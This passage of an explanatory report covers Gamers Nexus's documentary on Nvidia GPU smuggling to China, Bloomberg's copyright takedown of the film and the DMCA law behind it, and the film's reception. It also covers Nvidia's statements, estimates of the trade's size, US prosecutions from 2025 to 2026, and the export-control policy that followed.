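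No court ruled on the claim. YouTube restored the film because Bloomberg did not sue within the 10-day waiting period, and would have restored it even if the clip had infringed. Neither company appears to have sued the other since. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, so Bloomberg did not lose its claim by letting the 10 days pass.

### Why people seldom sue over a false notice

Under Section 512(f), a person is liable for damages, including legal costs, if they "knowingly materially misrepresent" that material is infringing. In practice, most claimants avoid liability because the misrepresentation has to be knowing.

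The leading case began in 2007, when Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's small child dancing to a Prince song. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp. and the new wrinkle*, a lawyer's commentary in Game Developer, predicted consequences for companies that send notices to YouTube and app stores. But the court also held that an owner who honestly believes the use is unfair is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018.

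Gamers Nexus would therefore have had to prove what Bloomberg's lawyers believed, and showing that their fair-use analysis was weak would not have been enough. If the security guard was right that the lawyers had reviewed the claim, proving that they never considered fair use would be even harder. A New York court would also not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

Some of these claims do survive the early stages. Goldman's *Do DMCA Takedown Notices Need to Expressly Refer to the Lack of Fair Use?* describes one by PlayerAuctions, a marketplace for virtual items. Take-Two, which publishes Grand Theft Auto, had made it remove users' listings and then sued it for infringement. PlayerAuctions countersued under section 512(f), saying the listings contained none of Take-Two's copyrighted material, and the judge refused to dismiss the counterclaim. But PlayerAuctions was already in court and paying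 lawyers, whereas Gamers Nexus would have had to start a case over a film that was due back within weeks.

A lawsuit would also have let Bloomberg demand documents, which Gamers Nexus had reason to worry about. In separate litigation over sales commissions, the bank Capital One subpoenaed the channel for the identities of viewers who had clicked on its links. Notebookcheck reports that Gamers Nexus withdrew from its lawsuits against Capital One, PayPal and others, which let it protect its viewers' privacy and its sources. A similar demand from Bloomberg could have been much more damaging because the smuggling film relies on several people whom Burke promised not to name.

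### Burke's theories about the motive

In his video about the strike, Burke suggested several reasons why Bloomberg might have wanted the film gone, and said he was speculating. Woznicki lists six of them. Bloomberg had a competing video about Chinese AI data centres, whose views reportedly rose after the takedown. It had run sponsored content for Nvidia and often interviewed Jensen Huang. It had business interests in China, and it allegedly received money from the government of Singapore, a suspected transit point for smuggled GPUs. It had praised PayPal, which Gamers Nexus was suing. Burke also suggested that Bloomberg wanted to control the flow of political news.

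Several of these describe real commercial interests, but none is backed by a document or witness linking it to the notice. A large news company may simply have a legal department that looks for unlicensed footage and sends notices, which would explain the badly placed timestamps at least as well. Burke's suspicion is common among YouTubers. Hallinan and colleagues found that creators often accuse claimants of using copyright for censorship, harassment or extortion.

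*‘I terminated this channel’*, by the international investigative reporting network OCCRP, documents fake copyright claims against news outlets, including one that had reported on the luxury handbags of a politician's wife. Bloomberg's case differs because the film did contain the disputed footage. In all these cases, the accused outlet has to get its reporting back online itself.

### What the removal cost, and what it brought in

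YouTube removed the film within four days of its release, and a YouTube video often gets a large share of its views in its first weeks. Gamers Nexus asked viewers to share the film when it returned, because it expected the days without views to make YouTube less likely to recommend it. That is plausible, but without daily viewing figures nobody outside the company can say how many views the film lost. The channel could probably absorb the lost advertising money, since its funding comes mainly from viewers.

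Meanwhile, channels such as TechFusion uploaded copies of the film, and ChinaTalk's interview with Burke linked to one of them. Views of those copies did not count towards the original's total.

The dispute also brought Gamers Nexus attention. Its post announcing the New York trip got nearly 40,000 likes, while the most-liked of its next nine posts got about 22,000. The fundraising sale was still open when YouTube removed the film. The channel later wrote that it had many more USB sticks to fill than expected, and joked that it might have bought every 128 GB drive the retailer Micro Center had in the country. Some of the orders came before the takedown, so it's unclear how many Bloomberg's claim prompted.

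Some months later, before releasing another investigation on its second channel, Gamers Nexus asked viewers to download the video as soon as it appeared. It told them they could reupload it, but only if someone had it taken down.

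## How the film was received and what later evidence shows

Jordan Schneider gave the film its warmest public review, telling Burke in the ChinaTalk interview that the GPU and tariff films were "two of the most remarkable pieces of journalism I've seen this year". Schneider had tried for years, in English and in Chinese, to get guests from mainland China onto his own shows and failed, while Burke had Shenzhen traders explaining their business on camera. He also thought Burke's long experience with hardware mattered, because newspapers often assign the chip beat to reporters who have to learn the subject from scratch. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, also carried the interview, so the film reached policy readers who probably don't watch graphics-card reviews.

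The trade press mostly summarised the film and then covered its removal. Law treated the black market as the predictable result of sanctions. Woznicki called Gamers Nexus one of the most popular and respected technology channels.

A year later the film was a finalist for an Online Journalism Award. Online News Association's *Congratulations to the finalists of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (2026) lists Gamers Nexus with Technical.ly and InvestigateWest in the small-newsroom category for technology reporting. The association planned to announce that winner on September 3, 2026, but its list from that day, Online News Association's *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (2026), has no entry for technology reporting. (Bloomberg News won two prizes, for science reporting and for coverage of AI.)

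Gamers Nexus oversells the film twice in its award entry. It says the team "discovered" an emerging black market, although Burke got the idea from Reuters. It also says the team met some of the smugglers working in the US, but the film includes only one, the buyer of used RTX 4090s, and Burke never met him.

### Objections to the film

Some viewers complained that everybody already knew about the smuggling, and by August 2025 this was largely true of people who followed the subject. Burke and Benson's timeline includes a Reuters report, published four days before the film, that US officials had hidden location trackers in some server shipments, including shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. The film added detail about how much a buyer makes on a card, what a shop charges to double its memory, and how openly people sell the cards. Little of this had been shown on camera before.

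Schneider, who said he was playing the part of an Nvidia representative, raised a more serious objection, that the filmed trade is mostly in single cards, not full racks. Burke pointed to the servers in Taiwan and told ChinaTalk that a Chinese company can also use a GPU abroad over the internet, although this is slow if the company has a lot of data in China.

The point about remote use is weaker than it sounds, because renting a GPU in Malaysia is not smuggling, and in 2025 US policy largely allowed it. An earlier guest on Schneider's show had argued in favour of it because Washington could cut off a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in western China. So the objection holds for what Burke filmed. Schneider assumed there was an "enormous iceberg" beneath this, but the film can't show its size.

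Others object that the channel courts controversy. Notebookcheck had described its shift from enthusiast hardware to investigations of companies and fellow reviewers, and thought Burke was bound to go after Nvidia eventually. Harsher critics suspect he picks targets to get clicks. Viewer funding frees the channel from advertisers, but it also rewards stories that make viewers angry enough to pay for them. The film does not establish any corruption, although Burke put the word in its full title.

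On the other hand, Burke told ChinaTalk that political stories risk driving away people who come for reviews of computer cases. The reviewers at Hardware Unboxed, a similar channel, had more or less told him that they didn't want to do such stories. Burke's motives are a reason to be careful with his claims in the film about what Nvidia knows, but they have no bearing on whether the repair shop in Zhengzhou built a 48 GB card on camera.

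The film's length also put some people off. In the AnandTech thread *Gamers Nexus investigating Chinese GPU black market*, one poster refused to watch it and doubted that Burke had gone as deep as he claimed. Another replied that the video has timestamps, so viewers can skip to the relevant interview.

### Nvidia's statements in 2025

Nvidia made its best-known statements about smuggling before the film came out. On April 30, 2025, the AI company Anthropic called for stricter export controls and cited smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia told CNBC that American firms should compete instead of telling "tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics are somehow smuggled" in these ways.

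Both examples were real cases reported by customs authorities, but they were poor evidence of a trade in AI hardware. The lobster van held 70 GPUs, and the woman with the false belly, stopped by Chinese customs officers in 2022, was carrying ordinary computer processors and phones.

Jensen Huang made his "no evidence" remark to Bloomberg on May 19, and added that countries and companies that buy from Nvidia watch themselves carefully because they want to keep buying. The "no evidence" claim was too strong even then, because in February Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia GPUs. TechCrunch put the case at $390 million, and Nvidia had declined to comment on it.

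From July the company used a different argument. After the Financial Times reported large-scale smuggling, it told CNBC that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because Nvidia provides service and support only for authorised products. On August 5, when the US Justice Department announced two arrests in California, Nvidia told TechCrunch that the case "demonstrates that smuggling is a nonstarter" and that even small exporters face thorough review.

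These later statements acknowledge that people smuggle GPUs and claim only that it isn't worthwhile. Burke replied that, according to prosecutors, the two people in California had shipped tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips before anyone caught them, which he called "a pretty good starter". He is right that arrests reveal little about smuggling schemes that haven't led to arrests.

Vinci Chow's dealings with suppliers suggest that Nvidia's argument about support is stronger for complete servers than for single cards, for which the Zhengzhou shop provides the support that Nvidia won't. Nvidia does not appear to have responded publicly to the film itself.

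### How large the trade is

The Financial Times estimated in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened export controls that spring. It based its reporting on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. It found traders selling a rack of eight B200s, a data-centre GPU two steps newer than the H100, for about $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy roughly 2,000 racks, or about 16,000 GPUs. The real number could be higher because some of the chips sold were older and cheaper.

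A month earlier the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from scattered reports, advertisements and court cases. If the Financial Times' rate had continued for a year, the total would be about 65,000 B200s, which is less than half the central figure but well inside the range. Both figures are estimates, and they agree only roughly.

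Both are hard to reconcile with a trade that consists of people driving around America buying used gaming cards. The buyer in the film sells his RTX 4090s for about $2,300 each, so $1 billion in sales would require about 435,000 cards. Most of the money is almost certainly in accelerators and servers, the part of the trade Burke was least able to film.

There is also evidence that the controls cause shortages. In June 2025 The Information reported that a lack of Nvidia GPUs had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Three days earlier a senior US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek was using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the rules. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully bought H800s. Smuggling and shortages can coexist, as they do in Chow's account of Hong Kong.

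### The prosecutions

Court cases are a better test of the film than the estimates, because prosecutors have access to bank records, messages and shipping documents. The main US cases announced since August 2025 are these:

| Announced | Defendants | Goods | Charge or plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Two Chinese nationals | H100s, RTX 4090s and others, worth tens of millions of dollars | Charged |
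| November 2025, Florida | Four people | 400 A100s exported, plus blocked attempts to ship H100s and H200s | Charged |
| December 2025, Texas | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly so | Both pleaded guilty |
| March 2026, New York | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers and other technology | One pleaded guilty in October 2026, and the company's co-founder denies the charges |
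| October 2026, California | The owner of a technology company | Over $300 million of servers | Arrested and charged |

The August 2025 case is the closest to the film because it includes RTX 4090s. It also came before the film, and Burke discussed it with Schneider.

The New York case is by far the largest. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, when the Commerce Department tightened its rule. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the US. His plea is strong evidence that some servers are diverted, but it doesn't prove the case against the other two defendants or the full $2.5 billion. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's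 Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

In the latest case, federal agents arrested the owner of a California company, who is accused of helping to smuggle servers with restricted Nvidia components (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Prosecutors say the goods went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). These allegations have not yet been proven.

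EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* compares five prosecutions and finds a pattern of companies that appeared legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. The records include an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds a similar pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four cases, and points out that the budget of the agency policing the trade is only a fraction of the trade's value.

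These cases support the film's central claim that restricted GPUs reach China in large numbers, and they largely answer the objection about racks. They also make Burke's account of the servers in Taiwan more believable, although none of them is known to involve the firm he visited. But the usual route in the court records differs from the one he filmed. The people in these cases bought new servers in bulk through companies that looked respectable, while the film's one US supplier buys used cards from private sellers. Viewers who assume the film shows the whole trade would overestimate the importance of used gaming cards.

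The prosecutions give Burke less support on Nvidia's own role. Prosecutors did not charge the company in any of the five cases in the table. Defendants who forge paperwork and relabel goods are usually trying to deceive someone, and they would need to deceive the supplier, among others. That counts somewhat against the idea that Nvidia knowingly lets the goods through, but the company could still be failing to check carefully.

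Some of the trade may not require smuggling. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies based in the US, some of which had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether such a deal breaks the law depends on who ends up with the chips and what the seller knew.

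### Policy since the film

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department made public Hsu's guilty plea to smuggling H200 chips. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department wrote this into its rules in January 2026, allowing Nvidia to export the chip with a licence. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so its score under the export formula is nearly seven times that of the H20.

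The Chinese government then became the obstacle, urging technology companies to choose domestic chips such as Huawei's. According to Asia Times, China had imported no H200s by May 2026. That month, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the decision was ultimately Beijing's.

On May 15, 2026, as Trump left Beijing after a summit, Chinese customs also began stopping imports of a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2. Nvidia had designed the card to comply with the US rules and started selling it in China in August 2025, the month the film came out. One Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times argued that AI developers had been using the card as a back channel to Nvidia's Blackwell technology. The traders Burke met could say that import restrictions were purely an American concern, but that premise of the film no longer holds for at least one Nvidia card.

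Smuggling could fall if buyers who lose a legal card turn to Chinese products, as Beijing wants, or rise if they look for a smuggled RTX 5090 instead. Some observers doubt that many buyers will switch to Chinese cards, because the RTX 5080 is still legal under US rules and several times faster than the best Chinese alternative.

The main US proposal aimed directly at smuggling is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in May 2025. It would require makers of high-end AI chips to be able to verify where a chip is and to report any that have been diverted. This would address the lack of reliable tracking after a card leaves the factory, which the film shows clearly. But if the check depends on the circuit board, a repair shop that moves the GPU to a new board might remove the check.

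The Commerce Department also said it would require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five transit countries, with an exception for US-headquartered firms, according to EconoTimes. Malaysia had introduced its own permits in July 2025 for exporting and transshipping American AI chips.

There is little sign that the film influenced any of this. The Chip Security Act, Malaysia's permits and the hidden trackers all came before it, and the H200 decision moved away from stricter enforcement. Burke did want to reach officials. He told ChinaTalk that the one follow-up he had promised viewers was an interview about GPU smuggling with any politician he could find, whatever their views.

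### The channel's later investigations

In its next large projects, Gamers Nexus moved from where Nvidia's chips go to how governments use them. Around the turn of 2026, it published a video on Nvidia's partnership with Palantir. The channel says the video also covers wrongful arrests caused by facial-recognition software and the use of AI to predict who will commit a crime.

About a month later, Gamers Nexus released a full-length documentary on Chinese memory makers, for which the team went through two decades of documents. Viewers had been asking about these companies since memory prices rose sharply. The film covers CXMT, which makes the working memory used in computers, YMTC, which makes the flash memory used in solid-state drives, and Fujian Jinhua. The US had put export restrictions on Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and on YMTC in 2022, so the documentary bears on whether China can replace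 technology it can't buy, a question the GPU film mostly leaves aside.

Burke has also kept the funding model. On *THE AI SURVEILLANCE DYSTOPIA*, a fundraising page for a series planned over three months, Gamers Nexus again sells bundles from $55. The channel describes the subject as "what we think is corruption of tech companies and governments", campaigns against the right to repair, and raids on homes over "unlicensed" electronics. On a later page, *THE DATA DRAGNET*, it offers rewards for another series, with the first wave due to ship in January 2027.
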